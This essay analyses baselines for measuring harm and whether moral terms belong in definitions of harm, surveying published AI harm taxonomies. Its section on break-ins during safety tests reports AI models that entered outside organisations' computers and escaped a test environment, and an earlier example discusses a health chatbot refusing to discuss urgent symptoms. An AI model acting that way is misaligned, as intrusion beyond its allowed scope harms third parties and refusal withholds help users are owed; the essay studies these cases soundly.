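Richens and colleagues suggest a placebo as the default for measuring the harm done by a medicine, and standard clinical policy as the default for negligent medical decisions. In their version of the golf clubs example, Alice does not give Bob a set that he would like. She has no ethical obligation to do so, so the default is that she gives him nothing, and the harm is 0. If Alice is instead a clerk in a golf shop and Bob has already paid, she is obliged to hand the clubs over. That becomes the default, and the harm is 1 − 0 = 1. Bob goes without clubs in both versions and wants them equally in both, so the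 difference in harm comes from Alice's obligation.

Harm by a doctor and by a bystander is measured in the same way, against a default, but the default depends on their duties. When guidelines require treatment and a doctor neglects to give it, the default is treatment. The patient's death is worse than what treatment would have achieved, so the omission counts as harm. When a passer-by with no duty of care does nothing, the default is also doing nothing, so the harm is zero.

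Richens and colleagues deny that the default has to be the morally preferable action. They treat it as a point of comparison, like the control group in a drug trial, and argue that we can't say whether something was harmful without specifying what we are comparing it with. They are right about the formula, which contains no moral term, but they used a moral judgement to choose the default in the clerk's and doctor's cases.

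### A default utility

In *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, Beckers, Chockler and Halpern set a default level of well-being instead of a default action. Utilities run from 0 for the worst outcome to 1 for the best, and *d* is the default utility. An action harms a person if the first two of these conditions hold, and strictly harms her if all three do:

- **H1.** The utility of the actual outcome is below *d*.
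- **H2.** The action, rather than some alternative, caused this outcome rather than a better one.
- **H3.** The actual outcome is no better for her than the one that the alternative would in fact have produced.

H2 and H3 differ in how one imagines the alternative. To test for causation under H2, one may hold some facts fixed as they actually were, while under H3 one lets everything happen as it would have in the alternative.

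Their main example is a self-driving car approaching a stationary car on a motorway. It will hit the car within 8 seconds, but its design assumes that Bob, the driver, needs 10 seconds to take over, so it steers into the safety fence and injures him. Bob's utility is 0.5. It would have been 0 if the cars had collided and 1 if he had escaped unhurt. The default utility is 1.

H1 holds because 0.5 is below 1. H2 also holds. If we hold fixed the fact that the car did not hit the stationary car, Bob would have been unhurt had his car not steered into the fence, so steering into the fence caused an outcome of 0.5 rather than 1. H3 depends on which options the car had. The manufacturer recognises only two, steering into the fence or doing nothing. Doing nothing would in fact have led to the collision and a utility of 0, so on this view H3 fails, and the car harmed Bob but did not strictly harm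 him. Bob adds a third option, alerting him, and claims that he would then have swerved around the obstacle and ended up at 1. If he is right, H3 holds and the car strictly harmed him. The definition makes the disagreement precise without settling it, which is all Beckers and colleagues want from it.

Both sides accept a default of 1. Someone who thought a driver in this position could expect no better than a minor injury might set the default at 0.5. H1 would then fail, so the car would not have harmed Bob.

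Beckers and colleagues offer no general recipe for choosing the default, and regard its flexibility as an advantage. In the golf clubs case, their default is that Robin has no clubs, because nothing suggests that he is "entitled to expect" any. If Robin has long been Batman's caddy and has received a new set at the start of every season, the default is that he has the clubs, and Batman harms him. A waiter who gets no tip is harmed in America, but not in a European country where nobody expects tips. "Entitled to expect" covers two things: the caddy can predict that he will get the clubs, and he may also have a claim to them. Beckers and colleagues do not have to say which sets the default, because the two coincide in their examples. The two differ for a worker whose employer has withheld part of her wages every month for years. She no longer expects to get the money, but she is still entitled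 to it.

A default action and a default utility each create difficulties that the other avoids. Suppose a doctor prescribes the standard drug and the patient has a rare and terrible allergic reaction. If standard care is the default action, the doctor performed it, so the harm is zero. Beckers and colleagues avoid this result because the patient's utility has fallen below the default level. Richens and colleagues would reply that the comparison should be with no treatment. They object to a default utility with an example in which Alice, who has no obligation to Bob, keeps her golf clubs rather than giving them to him. Eve then robs Bob, which she wouldn't have dared to do if he had been holding a club. The robbery can count as harm only if the default utility is higher than Bob's utility afterwards. But then Alice's decision also meets H1 and H2, so the omission problem returns. Using a separate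 default action for each person solves this, but it requires deciding what each person's default should be.

### One refusal under three baselines

Suppose a man tells a chatbot that his calf is swollen and painful after a long flight. He gives enough detail to suggest a blood clot, but the chatbot replies only that it cannot discuss symptoms. He waits a week, and by then the clot has reached his lungs. The lasting damage leaves him at 60 on a scale of 0 to 100. Other chatbots usually add that anyone whose symptoms last three days should see a doctor. This chatbot's supplier advertises it as a health assistant, so suppose it owes users a warning when their symptoms are urgent.

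| Baseline | What he would have done | His well-being then | Harm of the refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doing nothing: the chatbot is offline | Waited a week | 60 | 60 − 60 = 0 |
| Usual practice: the standard advice | Seen a doctor after three days | 70 | 70 − 60 = 10 |
| What is owed: an urgent warning | Gone to hospital that day | 85 | 85 − 60 = 25 |

These results come from Richens and colleagues' formula with three different default actions. Beckers and colleagues' conditions give the same pattern. His actual utility is 0.60. If the default is also 0.60, H1 fails and there is no harm. If the default is 0.70 or 0.85, H1 holds. H2 and H3 also hold, because the chatbot could have warned him and his utility would then have been 0.85. In both cases, therefore, the refusal strictly harmed him.

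An investigator can fill in the first two rows by asking what the man would have done without the chatbot and by testing what other chatbots tell people. The third row depends on what a supplier owes its users. Someone who thinks it owes them no medical advice would enter 60 there, and the harm would drop from 25 to 0, although nobody disagrees about clots, doctors or what the man would have done.

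The taxonomy in *AgentDoG* (2026), a framework for diagnosing unsafe behaviour in AI agents, uses a further baseline, the agent's "intended function". Its category "Functional & Opportunity Harm" covers inaction and missed opportunities that result from an agent's failure to perform that function. The refusal belongs there if the chatbot's function is to give health advice, but not if it is to sell train tickets. One can usually establish a product's function without moral argument. But a developer who describes the function narrowly enough will have fewer harms to report.

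### Can the baseline stay amoral?

Some recent technical work defines harm without moral terms, so applying the definitions doesn't require deciding what people are owed. *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which concerns software that learns from rewards, compares two actions, one of which works better on average. A person is harmed if that action leaves her with a worse outcome than the other would have, and the "harm rate" is the proportion of people harmed. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) uses both the counterfactual approach and the causal approach of Beckers and colleagues, and measures harm against a stipulated baseline decision.

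A moral assumption can guide the choice of baseline even when the baseline is defined without moral words. In *Statistical Decision Theory with Counterfactual Loss* (2025), a judge decides how strictly to treat an arrestee. The arrestee suffers harm if the judge imposes supervision or detention when a more lenient decision would also have led to no crime. Whether it would have is a factual question. But an arrestee who would have committed a crime unless detained suffers no harm of this kind when he is detained, though he loses as much freedom as any other detainee. This comparison makes sense to someone who already believes that preventing a crime justifies detaining him.

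Statistical baselines have a different weakness. They change whenever common practice does. If every chatbot began refusing medical questions without giving advice, the figure in the second row of the table would fall to 60 and the man would no longer count as harmed, though he would be just as ill. The worker whose employer always withholds part of her wages would not count as harmed either.

Sawant and Stensrud (2025), in *Counterfactual Harm*, describe a related problem in medicine, where the usual comparison is with the current standard of care. They rank six outcomes of latent tuberculosis from death (1) to a full cure without side effects (6), and invent trial results for three options:

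| Option | Outcomes | Average rank |
|---|---|---|
| No treatment | One-sixth die (1); five-sixths stay latent (4) | 3.5 |
| Strong antibiotics | Half develop extensively drug-resistant disease (2); half recover with side effects (5) | 3.5 |
| Weak antibiotics | Five-sixths develop less resistant disease (3); one-sixth recover fully (6) | 3.5 |

Strong antibiotics leave at most half of patients worse off than no treatment would, and weak antibiotics leave at most half worse off than strong ones would. A hospital that switches whenever at least as many patients gain as lose will therefore move from no treatment to strong antibiotics, and then to weak ones. Yet weak antibiotics leave at least two-thirds of patients worse off than no treatment would. Neither switch looked harmful on balance because the baseline for the second was strong antibiotics instead of no treatment.

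Sawant and Stensrud conclude that harm is better defined as a loss of expected utility. The three options tie under that definition if their ranks are used as utilities. Their objection applies to definitions that count how many people do worse and ignore by how much. It is weaker against Richens and colleagues, who measure harm and benefit in units of utility. A hospital that weighs harm and benefit equally is comparing expected utilities, so it cannot cycle through the options. Keeping the baseline fixed at no treatment would also have exposed the problem.

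An amoral baseline is possible, but people will often have moral reasons for preferring one baseline to another. Whether that makes the resulting notion of harm moralised would depend on where the moral judgement enters.

 

A taxonomy's editors might choose the baseline "compared with a user who received an urgent warning" because they believe that suppliers owe users a warning. Someone who rejects that belief can still apply the baseline and get 25. If the baseline is "compared with what the user was owed", nobody can calculate a result without first deciding what suppliers owe users. Only the second notion is moralised, whatever the editors' motives for choosing the first. Choosing a new default for each case according to who had an obligation, as Richens and colleagues do with the clerk and the doctor, also makes the notion moralised.

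A taxonomy can therefore keep morality out of its definition by stating a baseline in factual terms and applying it to every case. It can also record more than one comparison, as with the misread scan. The choice of baseline still matters, even when it is stated openly. If a taxonomy compares every case with what would have happened if the AI had done nothing, its list of harms will omit most withheld help, and a reader who sees only the list won't know what is missing.

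### Values about well-being

De Villiers-Botha argues that the counterfactual comparative account only appears neutral between theories of well-being, which is a different objection from saying that it is not morally neutral. On her view, people call an event harmful when it affects someone's well-being in the right way, and the account matches their judgements only when the event also leaves that person worse off than they would otherwise have been. Robin's well-being hardly suffers, for example, although he is worse off without the clubs. The philosopher whom Knight chokes would otherwise have fared worse, but his well-being plainly does suffer. She therefore traces the omission problem and the pre-emption problem to the same source. She is more hopeful about neutrality in her later article, *Harm as negative prudential value*, which offers a non-comparative definition of harm that is meant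 not to presuppose a substantive theory of well-being.

Figures such as the 60 for the man with the clot depend on value judgements, even if a definition of harm can be neutral, but those judgements are prudential. One can judge that a broken leg is bad for a burglar without deciding whether he deserved it. An amoral notion of harm has to exclude moral values, but not prudential ones.

An assessor must also decide whose values to use. Beckers and colleagues normally use the utility function of the person affected, but they allow that a parent's might replace a child's in judging whether refusing the child ice cream does harm. One might prefer the parent's because parents know better what is good for children, which is a prudential reason, or because they have the right to decide, which is a moral one. Either way, assessors who use different people's values can reach different figures from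 the same facts, so a record of harm should state whose values it uses as well as its baseline.

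## Why build wrongness into the definition?

A taxonomy can define harm without moral terms, but some writers on AI include them. Some count only wrongful setbacks as harm, others count violations of rights, and others count injustices to social groups.

### Three moralised definitions

The wrongful-setback definition comes from Feinberg, who developed it for the harm principle and counted as harms only setbacks to interests that are also wrongs. *Beyond the individual* (Smuha, 2021), an article on how the European Union should regulate AI, defines harm as "a wrongful setback to or thwarting of an interest". *Taking Algorithms to Courts*, by Metcalf, Moss and colleagues, defines it as "a wrongful impairment or setback of a person's, entity's, or society's interests". The privacy scholars Daniel Solove and Danielle Citron, whom Diberardino and colleagues quote, use almost the same words but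 leave out "wrongful", which makes their definition amoral.

A definition of harm based on rights doesn't require a setback to someone's interests. Smuha moves towards such a definition by including non-physical harm "such as the breach of a right". Suppose a company keeps a customer's personal data longer than the law allows, but she is no worse off as a result. The company has still breached her right to data protection. Smuha can call this a setback because she allows that interests can be legal as well as physical, psychological, financial or social. But if everyone has a legal interest in having their rights respected, every breach sets back an interest, so requiring a setback doesn't exclude any breaches.

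Definitions based on group injustice appear mostly in work on representational harm, which concerns how AI systems portray groups. *Measuring What Matters* (2025), a study of the measures researchers use to evaluate AI ethics, quotes Shelby's definition, under which these harms occur when systems "reinforce the subordination of social groups along the lines of identity". An image generator that draws company directors only as men could meet this definition even if no particular woman has lost anything because of it.

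Some of these definitions are more openly moral than others. *The Generative AI Ethics Playbook* (2025) refers to beliefs that can reproduce "unjust societal hierarchies", so applying its definition requires a view about justice. *Taxonomizing Representational Harms using Speech Act Theory* (2025) refers to "harmful social hierarchies", and defines a hierarchy broadly as a systematic arrangement that gives some people or groups more power, status or opportunity than others. A university fits that description, so the definition relies on the word "harmful" to pick out the relevant hierarchies. The definition is moralised if "harmful" means "unjust", but it could be amoral if "harmful" means that the hierarchy leaves the people at the bottom worse off.

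The information scholar Anna Lauren Hoffmann's "dignitary harm" is similarly mixed. As Diberardino and colleagues describe it, a system does dignitary harm when it undermines a person's self-respect or otherwise has unequal social effects. Losing self-respect is bad for a person no matter who is to blame, so that part of the definition needs no moral term. Inequality is different, because a person can be disadvantaged by it without feeling any worse.

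### What the moral term is for

A moral term in the definition helps pick out the harms that call for redress. If a shop loses customers to a rival with better recommendation software, its owner is worse off, but nobody owes her compensation. An amoral taxonomy lists her loss under "loss of income", alongside those of people a chatbot has defrauded.

Consent makes a similar difference. Placani (2017), in *When the Risk of Harm Harms*, cites the legal maxim *volenti non fit injuria*, "no injury is done to the willing." If researchers warn a volunteer in a drug trial that she might feel sick, and she does, she has no complaint against them, provided she consented freely and knew what she was agreeing to.

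Two American cases that Metcalf and colleagues discuss suggest that courts look for both a wrong and a loss. In the first, Black video creators sued YouTube for putting their videos into a restricted mode, which hid the videos from minors and stopped the creators from earning money from them. Despite this loss, the court would not consider their claim of racial discrimination because they had no evidence that the discrimination was intentional. The second was a class action against Spokeo, a company that had published inaccurate information about people. Together with an earlier case about surveillance, it established that a "bare procedural violation", with no concrete loss, does not entitle someone to a hearing in federal court. Requiring both a wrong and a loss is close to Feinberg's overlap, and anyone who thinks the Spokeo rule is unjust has a reason to prefer a definition that counts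 the breach itself as the harm.

That definition also covers discrimination that leaves its victim no worse off. For example, a lender might offer members of one ethnic group loans at a higher rate, and a woman in that group might decline and find a cheaper loan elsewhere. An amoral list of harms would leave out her case unless it counted equal treatment as one of her interests.

A definition can, however, narrow harm without using a moral term. In *Needs, harms, and liberalism*, McLeod, Shaw and Tanyi want a definition that stops the harm principle from licensing the state to ban whatever people find offensive. They base theirs on needs that a living thing cannot give up, such as food. Someone harms a creature by damaging it in a way that reduces its ability to meet such needs, or by creating or prolonging surroundings that interfere with that ability. A jaguar with a broken tooth suffers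 harm because it hunts less well. A jaguar in a zoo usually suffers harm too, even if its keepers feed it regularly. For human beings, they add the capacity to judge what is just and to form a conception of a good life.

Offence and mild, brief pain are not harms under this definition. The shop owner's lost sales would count only if they left her less able to meet her needs. An assessor can decide all this without asking whether anyone acted wrongly. But the definition excludes much that people expect a list of AI harms to include. McLeod and colleagues give vandalism as an example of wronging people without harming them, so a delivery robot that wrecked someone's garden wall would probably not count as harming that person.

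### Can a risk be a harm?

Placani argues that exposing someone to a risk can itself wrong and harm her, even if the danger passes. Her argument covers only risks that someone deliberately imposes on another person, without consent and with the aim of hurting her. Suppose a man directs an AI agent to shut down the ventilators in a hospital, and the agent fails because an engineer happens to have disconnected the network. He has wronged the patients, because he tried to harm them without justification. Placani would say that he has also harmed them, because making someone a target denies her equal moral worth and so sets back her interest in dignity.

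Placani prefers this explanation to one based on autonomy. The legal philosopher John Oberdiek holds that a bullet passing close to your head wrongs you by taking away safe options, since one step to the left would have killed you. Placani replies that when a gunman fires at someone in a coma, the victim has no options to lose, yet the shot still matters morally.

Two other legal philosophers deny that risks can be harms. Heidi Hurd thinks the idea is circular, because a risk is always a risk of some further harm. Placani answers by distinguishing the harm of being targeted from the harm the attacker aims to cause. Stephen Perry argues that a person's interest in not being put at risk merely derives from her interest in not being injured, and that only setbacks to basic interests are harms. Placani points out that Perry assumes from the start that being put at risk affects no basic interest,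 although his own list of basic interests includes dignity.

Her answer to Hurd raises a problem of double counting. If being targeted is one harm and being shot is another, the victim of a successful shooting seems to suffer both. Placani replies that the final injury absorbs the earlier harm, so that only the injury counts. Suppose that an attack has a 1 per cent chance of causing an injury of severity 100, and that being targeted has a severity of 5. The usual formula gives a risk of 0.01 × 100 = 1. If being targeted is also a harm, and the injury absorbs it whenever the attack succeeds, the expected harm is:

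(0.99 × 5) + (0.01 × 100) = 5.95

Most of this total comes from an insult that is almost certain, and the victim may never learn of it.

Absorption fits badly with the rest of her view. If an attack denies the victim's equal worth, a successful attack does too, and the bullet wound does not make up for that. One would expect her to say that someone shot deliberately suffers more harm than someone who gets the same wound by accident.

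Healey's objection to invented interests is also relevant to Placani, who begins from an interest in not being wronged. That interest alone doesn't explain how a life goes worse. Dignity is a better candidate, but she doesn't offer an account of it. She does show that aiming to harm someone can wrong them without injuring them, which is enough for a definition based on rights. Her argument applies most clearly to malicious uses of AI, but most developers who release a dangerous system are not trying to hurt anyone. She allows that reckless and negligent risks can also damage dignity, though she doesn't say which ones do.

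### The case for keeping harm and wrong apart

Diberardino and colleagues want AI researchers to use both concepts and keep them separate. They think that conflating the two weakens claims about what companies must do. Whoever commits a wrong usually has to put it right, but someone who has suffered a harm isn't necessarily owed anything. A writer who calls a discriminatory credit system "harmful" without saying that it also wrongs people may make the lender's duties sound weaker than they are. This is a fair criticism of the many articles that never define harm. It has less force against Smuha, because readers who know her definition will understand that everything she calls a harm is also a wrong.

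Their other complaint is that researchers who think only of wrongful harms overlook two kinds of event. The first is harms that wrong nobody, such as the fair layoff. Another example is a radiation dose that a system predicts will be best for a cancer patient. The dose injures her body, but her doctors do not necessarily wrong her, though they might if it went against the clinical evidence or best practice. Similarly, a screening tool that gives a false alarm or misses a tumour can harm a patient without necessarily wronging her. Diberardino and colleagues think that such harms need remedies even if they are nobody's fault. They are right, because a hospital has good reason to record the side effects of treatments that it was justified in giving.

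There are also wrongs that harm nobody. For example, a company might discriminate against an applicant when its hiring system rejects her for a job she never wanted. The company would violate her rights, but by her own account of her interests she would lose nothing.

Their last example is a commercial algorithm, studied by Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues, that a large hospital system used to assign extra care. It used the cost of a patient's care to measure how ill the patient was, which biased it against Black patients. Those who missed out on extra care were both harmed and wronged. According to Diberardino and colleagues, the algorithm may also have wronged Black patients whose care it did not affect, because they relied on a system that discriminated against them. They add that it wronged the white patients who received extra care, even though it left them better off.

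The claim about white patients is hard to accept, because it isn't clear what they were owed and did not get. If the hospital owed all its patients a fair system, then it wronged them all equally, and saying that it wronged them no longer helps to identify whom it treated unjustly.

The table shows how each definition classifies these cases.

| Case | Amoral | Wrongful setback | Rights violation | Injustice to a group |
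|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fair layoff | Harm | No harm | No harm | No harm |
| Properly chosen radiation dose | Harm in one respect | No harm | No harm | No harm |
| Applicant rejected for her group, who loses nothing | No harm | No harm | Harm | Harm, if the rejection reinforces the group's low status |
| Black patients who missed extra care | Harm | Harm | Harm | Harm |
| White patients who received extra care | No harm | No harm | Harm only if they had a right to a fair system | No harm to their own group |

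The wrongful-setback definition covers the fewest cases. It excludes the layoff and the radiation dose because nobody did wrong, and the applicant because she lost nothing. The amoral definition also excludes the applicant, so anyone who adopts it and also cares about discrimination that leaves nobody worse off needs a separate way to record wrongs.

Diberardino and colleagues also use the example of a cook who accidentally cuts her finger. In a well-run kitchen the cut is probably just a harm. In a highly unsafe workplace it is probably also a wrong, even if the wound is identical. To decide whether it is a wrong, one has to know how the employer acted, which norms apply and what employers owe their staff. A nurse can treat the cut without knowing any of this, which is a practical reason to record the injury separately from any wrong.

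Smuha mentions in a footnote that the concept of harm changes as a society's norms change. Under her definition, a practice can become a harm, or stop being one, even if its effects on people stay the same. This could complicate comparisons of incident reports from different decades or countries.

### Did Feinberg separate them?

Diberardino and colleagues present the separation as Feinberg's own view, and criticise both Smuha and Metcalf and colleagues for defining harm as a wrongful setback. They are right that one of Feinberg's senses of "harm" has no moral content, but Smuha closely follows the usage in his harm principle. Her definition also suits her purpose reasonably well, since she is asking which uses of AI the law should restrain. Metcalf and colleagues write about lawsuits, where the question of who wronged whom is equally hard to avoid. The wrongful-setback definition would be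 a poor fit for a hospital's incident log, which has a different purpose.

Diberardino and colleagues quote Feinberg's *Harm to Others* as saying that there can be "harms that are not wrongs on balance", while Placani quotes the same sentence as "wrongs that are not harms on balance". In both versions, Feinberg adds that few wrongs are not to some extent harms. Placani's wording makes better sense of the passage, because the example she takes from it is a broken promise that happens to leave the promisee better off overall. Feinberg thought that the breach still set back the promisee's interest in determining her own future.

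By the same reasoning, he might have said that the rejected applicant suffered a slight harm. Diberardino and colleagues quote his phrase "rare nonharmful wrongs and common nonwrongful harms". His view therefore supports them more on the layoff and the radiation dose than on the applicant.

### Break-ins during safety tests

In 2026, several AI companies found that their models had broken into other organisations' computers during tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed that its Claude models had accessed three organisations' systems. Anthropic later reported a fourth incident. The models' task was to find hidden information by attacking a vulnerable system. Anthropic had told them that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but they were online because of a misunderstanding with a testing partner. OpenAI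 had already disclosed that its models had escaped from a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, an AI company. Doyle's *Gemini Crosses The Line In Cybersecurity Test* (2026) reports that Google confirmed Gemini had entered three companies' systems during a test.

These cases resemble the nap in Ripstein's example, since the intruder entered without permission and may have left the owner no worse off. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Suspends Cyber Evaluations After Finding Claude Accessed Real Company Systems* reports that two of the three organisations did not know about the intrusions until Anthropic told them. They could still have suffered a loss without noticing it. The Irish Times' *Anthropic’s Claude AI models hack into 3 outside groups during testing* (2026) describes one case in which a model extracted information and reached a database containing several hundred rows of data from a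 live system. If the records were confidential, the organisation lost some control over them, and it may also have had to pay someone to investigate, so it probably suffered a small setback.

It is less obvious who did wrong. Ripstein's intruder knew he was in someone else's house, whereas Anthropic believed its tests were isolated. If software cannot wrong anyone, any wrong must be the company's. Under the wrongful-setback definition, an investigator would then have to decide whether Anthropic had taken the care it owed to outsiders. IBTimes UK reports that the company admitted it could have done more to prevent the breaches. Under a rights-based definition, the investigator might not have to judge whether Anthropic was careful enough, because entering someone's computers without permission could violate a right even if the intruder had been careful.

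Under an amoral taxonomy, the intrusions would count as little or no harm, which seems a poor description of events that alarmed many people who work on AI safety. They could still count as hazards, since a model that can enter a company's systems by mistake could do serious damage another time. That would cover the danger, but not the complaint of an organisation that suffered no loss and still thinks it is owed an explanation and an apology.

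### Damage and wrongfulness in the law of delict

The law of delict, which deals with civil wrongs, provides redress only for wrongful harm, but does not include wrongfulness in the definition of harm. In South Africa, a person claiming compensation usually has to establish that she suffered harm, that the defendant's conduct was wrongful, that this conduct caused the harm, and that the defendant was at fault. Whether she suffered harm is a question of fact, while wrongfulness is a value judgement about whether the conduct was reasonable by the standards of the community. Fault concerns whether the defendant acted intentionally or negligently.

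Under this scheme, the patient who agreed to radiation has suffered bodily harm, but her claim fails because consent makes the treatment lawful. Self-defence and necessity can also make a harmful act lawful. The dismissed employee may have lost earnings, but her claim fails if the firm acted lawfully. The moral term in the wrongful-setback definition was meant to exclude such cases from redress, which delict does with a separate test of lawfulness.

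The applicant would need a different kind of claim, because she has nothing to claim for under the Aquilian action, the ordinary action for financial loss. The *actio iniuriarum* protects a person's body, dignity and reputation, and unwarranted discrimination on grounds of sex, colour or creed can infringe dignity. The claimant need not have lost money, or even have known about the infringement when it happened, as with a peeping tom. This comes close to the rights-violation definition, since infringing a personality right is itself the harm. But wrongfulness is still a separate question. A newspaper report can damage a politician's reputation and still be lawful, because it is true and its publication benefits the public.

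The *actio iniuriarum* also requires intention, so the applicant would probably lose if nobody had meant the hiring system to discriminate. If a model entered an organisation's computers by mistake, the organisation would have the same difficulty, though it might recover the cost of an investigation through the Aquilian action if it could prove negligence.

Courts do not completely separate fact from value, because they decide whether a loss is too remote from the conduct that led to it partly by considering what is reasonable, fair and just. But a judge can find that a claimant suffered harm and still dismiss her claim because the defendant did nothing wrongful. Under the wrongful-setback definition, the judge would have to say that she suffered no harm.

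## Which notion do published AI harm taxonomies use?

Most AI harm taxonomies either define harm without moral terms, as damage, loss or an adverse effect, or leave it undefined. They still include some entries that require a moral judgement to apply, such as "unfair discrimination" and "wrongful legal actions". None of the main taxonomies restricts harm to wrongful setbacks, as Smuha and Metcalf and colleagues do. Diberardino and colleagues found that the overwhelming majority of articles on algorithmic harm never define harm.

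### Harm as damage, loss or bad experience

*A Collaborative, Human-Centred Taxonomy of AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Harms* (Abercrombie, Benbouzid and colleagues, 2024) presents a taxonomy that a group of volunteers developed for AIAAIC's public repository of more than 1,500 incidents and issues involving AI, algorithms and automation. It defines harm as "physical, psychological or other form of damage to third-parties" that results from using such a system. "Third parties" evidently includes users, because the taxonomy lists addiction and over-reliance as harms. It has nine types of harm, divided into 69 specific harms, each with its own definition.

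Many of the specific definitions are as amoral as the general one. "Loss of life" covers accidental as well as deliberate deaths. "Bodily injury" can result from the malfunction, use or misuse of a system, so it includes injuries caused by a machine that works as intended. Other definitions contain a moral term. Discrimination is "unfair or inadequate treatment or arbitrary distinction" on grounds such as race, age or religion. "Increased competition" covers only the "inappropriate or unethical use of technology to gain market share". If a shop owner loses customers to a rival with better recommendation software, her loss therefore fits under "financial/earnings loss", which includes any income lost because of a system, rather than "increased competition".

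One entry, "Breach of ethics/values/norms", requires no damage. It is defined as an actual or perceived violation of a society's established values, or a deviation from them. An annotator could apply it without making a moral judgement of their own, even though it looks like the clearest case of a wrong that counts as a harm in itself. They would only have to find out what the society's norms are, even if they thought those norms mistaken.

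The moral entries come from human rights charters, including the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and the European Convention on Human Rights, which the volunteers drew on when they drafted their definitions. Abercrombie and colleagues compared their taxonomy with eight others and found that six also cover human rights and civil liberties, the same number as cover physical harm.

The volunteers also tested whether people could apply the definitions consistently. Between February and April 2024 they produced over 1,000 annotations of 39 incidents and measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which equals 1 when annotators agree perfectly. They then revised definitions that had led to conflicting classifications. Comparing how much annotators disagree about "unfair" and about "injury" would show whether moral terms make a taxonomy harder to use.

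Gipiškis, San Joaquin and colleagues (2024) wrote *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* for people who draft technical standards for general-purpose AI. They define harm as a "negative event or negative social development" that involves "value damage or loss" to people, property and the environment. "Value damage" is ambiguous. It could mean that something valuable has lost some of its worth, which is an amoral reading, or that a value such as fairness has suffered. They intended the definition to cover every systemic risk in the EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models, including risks to fundamental rights. This favours the second reading, although the definition contains no explicit moral term.

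The catalogue of AI's impacts by Gipiškis and colleagues has a section on bias. In statistics, "bias" can mean any systematic error, so the heading alone does not make the entry moralised. An engineer can record that a model makes more mistakes about one group than another without deciding whether the difference is unjust. Gipiškis and colleagues leave moral judgement to the step where someone decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

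Renee Shelby and colleagues surveyed 172 papers on the harms of algorithmic systems. They define these harms as adverse lived experiences that result from a system's deployment and operation. This general definition doesn't require that anyone did wrong, but the harm must affect somebody's experience. If a stalker secretly uses an app to read a woman's messages and never acts on what he learns, she has no adverse experience, so the definition doesn't count her as harmed. But one of their five categories, representational harm (defined earlier), is moralised.

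### Lists that define risk and leave harm open

The largest collection is *The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2026), a database from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and the University of Queensland. It lists 1,725 risks extracted from 74 earlier taxonomies and frameworks. It defines an AI risk as the possibility of an "unfortunate occurrence" associated with developing or deploying AI, and does not define harm separately. The phrase "unfortunate occurrence" comes from the Society for Risk Analysis. "Unfortunate" suggests an amoral notion, because a hailstorm can be unfortunate even though nobody has done anything wrong.

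Their subdomains include both "unfair discrimination and misrepresentation" and "unequal performance across groups". Suppose a speech-recognition system makes twice as many errors with one accent as with another. An auditor can establish unequal performance by counting the errors, but to file the case under unfair discrimination, they would also have to judge the difference unfair. Some of the moral language comes from the source documents, because the team recorded each risk as its authors had presented it.

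Slattery and colleagues also classify risks by cause, including intent. They count a risk as intentional if it is an expected outcome of pursuing a goal and unintentional if it is an unexpected one. Each label applies to 35 per cent of the coded risks, and the rest are unclear. Intent in this sense is not a reliable sign of wrongdoing. The firm in the fair layoff expected its employee to lose her job but did not wrong her, while a company that carelessly leaks medical records wrongs its customers without expecting to.

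The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, lets users of its framework decide what counts as harm. *Adding Structure to AI Harm* (Hoffmann and Frase, 2023) offers a standard framework for analysing incidents, and a summary for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute explains that organisations should customise it. To get a practical definition, they have to decide which types of harm to monitor and what they mean by "AI". CSET (2023) does distinguish tangible harm, which is observable, verifiable and definitive, from intangible harm, which cannot be directly observed or has no material or physical effect. This distinction doesn't depend on whether anyone acted wrongly, since a stolen car and a car wrecked by hail are both tangible losses.

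The framework's common categories include bias and rights violations, and users can add more. A trade union could use it to record every dismissal that involves an algorithm, while a civil rights group could record only the discriminatory ones. Both would be using the framework correctly, but their totals would not be comparable. The AI Incident Database's *List of taxonomies* includes both a CSET taxonomy and the MIT repository, so researchers using the database have to check which taxonomy a figure is based on.

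The EU's AI Act defines risk in the usual way but does not define harm. Its preamble mentions material and immaterial harm, including physical, psychological, societal and economic harm. The Act mainly sorts uses of AI, from prohibited and high-risk ones downwards. Some of its provisions use openly moral terms. The ban on social scoring, for instance, covers unfavourable treatment that is "unjustified or disproportionate" to a person's behaviour. The definition of a serious incident lists breaches of the law protecting fundamental rights separately from harm to health, property or the environment. A breach can therefore make an incident reportable without being classed as a harm, much as the law of delict separates wrongfulness from damage.

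The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published its AI Risk Management Framework in 2023. The framework defines risk similarly and groups examples of harm by whether they affect people, organisations or ecosystems. The examples of harm to people include damage to physical safety or economic opportunity, which fit an amoral notion, as well as damage to civil liberties and discrimination against a group. An earlier NIST draft, which Abercrombie and colleagues describe, classified technical features, socio-technical features and guiding principles for trustworthy AI, which are properties a system should have rather than harms.

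The 2026 International AI Safety Report divides risks by how they arise, into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. "Malicious" is a moral term, but it describes the person who misuses the system rather than the harm, since an engineered virus makes its victims just as ill if it escapes by accident.

| List | How it defines harm | Main categories | Entry that fits the other notion | Notion |
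|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIAAIC, Abercrombie and colleagues | Damage to third parties | Autonomy; physical; psychological; reputational; financial and business; human rights; societal and cultural; political and economic; environmental | Discrimination, as "unfair" treatment | Mixed |
| Standards catalogue, Gipiškis and colleagues | Negative event or development involving damage or loss | Impacts: physical; societal; financial; cyberattacks; weapons; bias; privacy; environment | Bias, if it means injustice | Amoral, though "value damage" is ambiguous |
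| Shelby and colleagues | Adverse lived experience | Representational; allocative; quality of service; interpersonal; social system | Representational harm, as subordination | Mixed |
| MIT, Slattery and colleagues | Undefined; risk is a possible "unfortunate occurrence" | Discrimination and toxicity; privacy and security; misinformation; malicious actors; human-computer interaction; socioeconomic and environmental; system safety | Unfair discrimination | Undefined, with moral entries |
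| CSET | Left to the user | Tangible; intangible | Rights violations | Undefined until customised |
| EU AI Act | Undefined; risk combines probability and severity of harm | Sorts uses of AI, not harms | "Unjustified" social scoring | Undefined, with separate moral tests |
| NIST framework | Undefined; risk combines probability and size of consequences | People; organisations; ecosystems | Discrimination against a group | Undefined, with moral entries |
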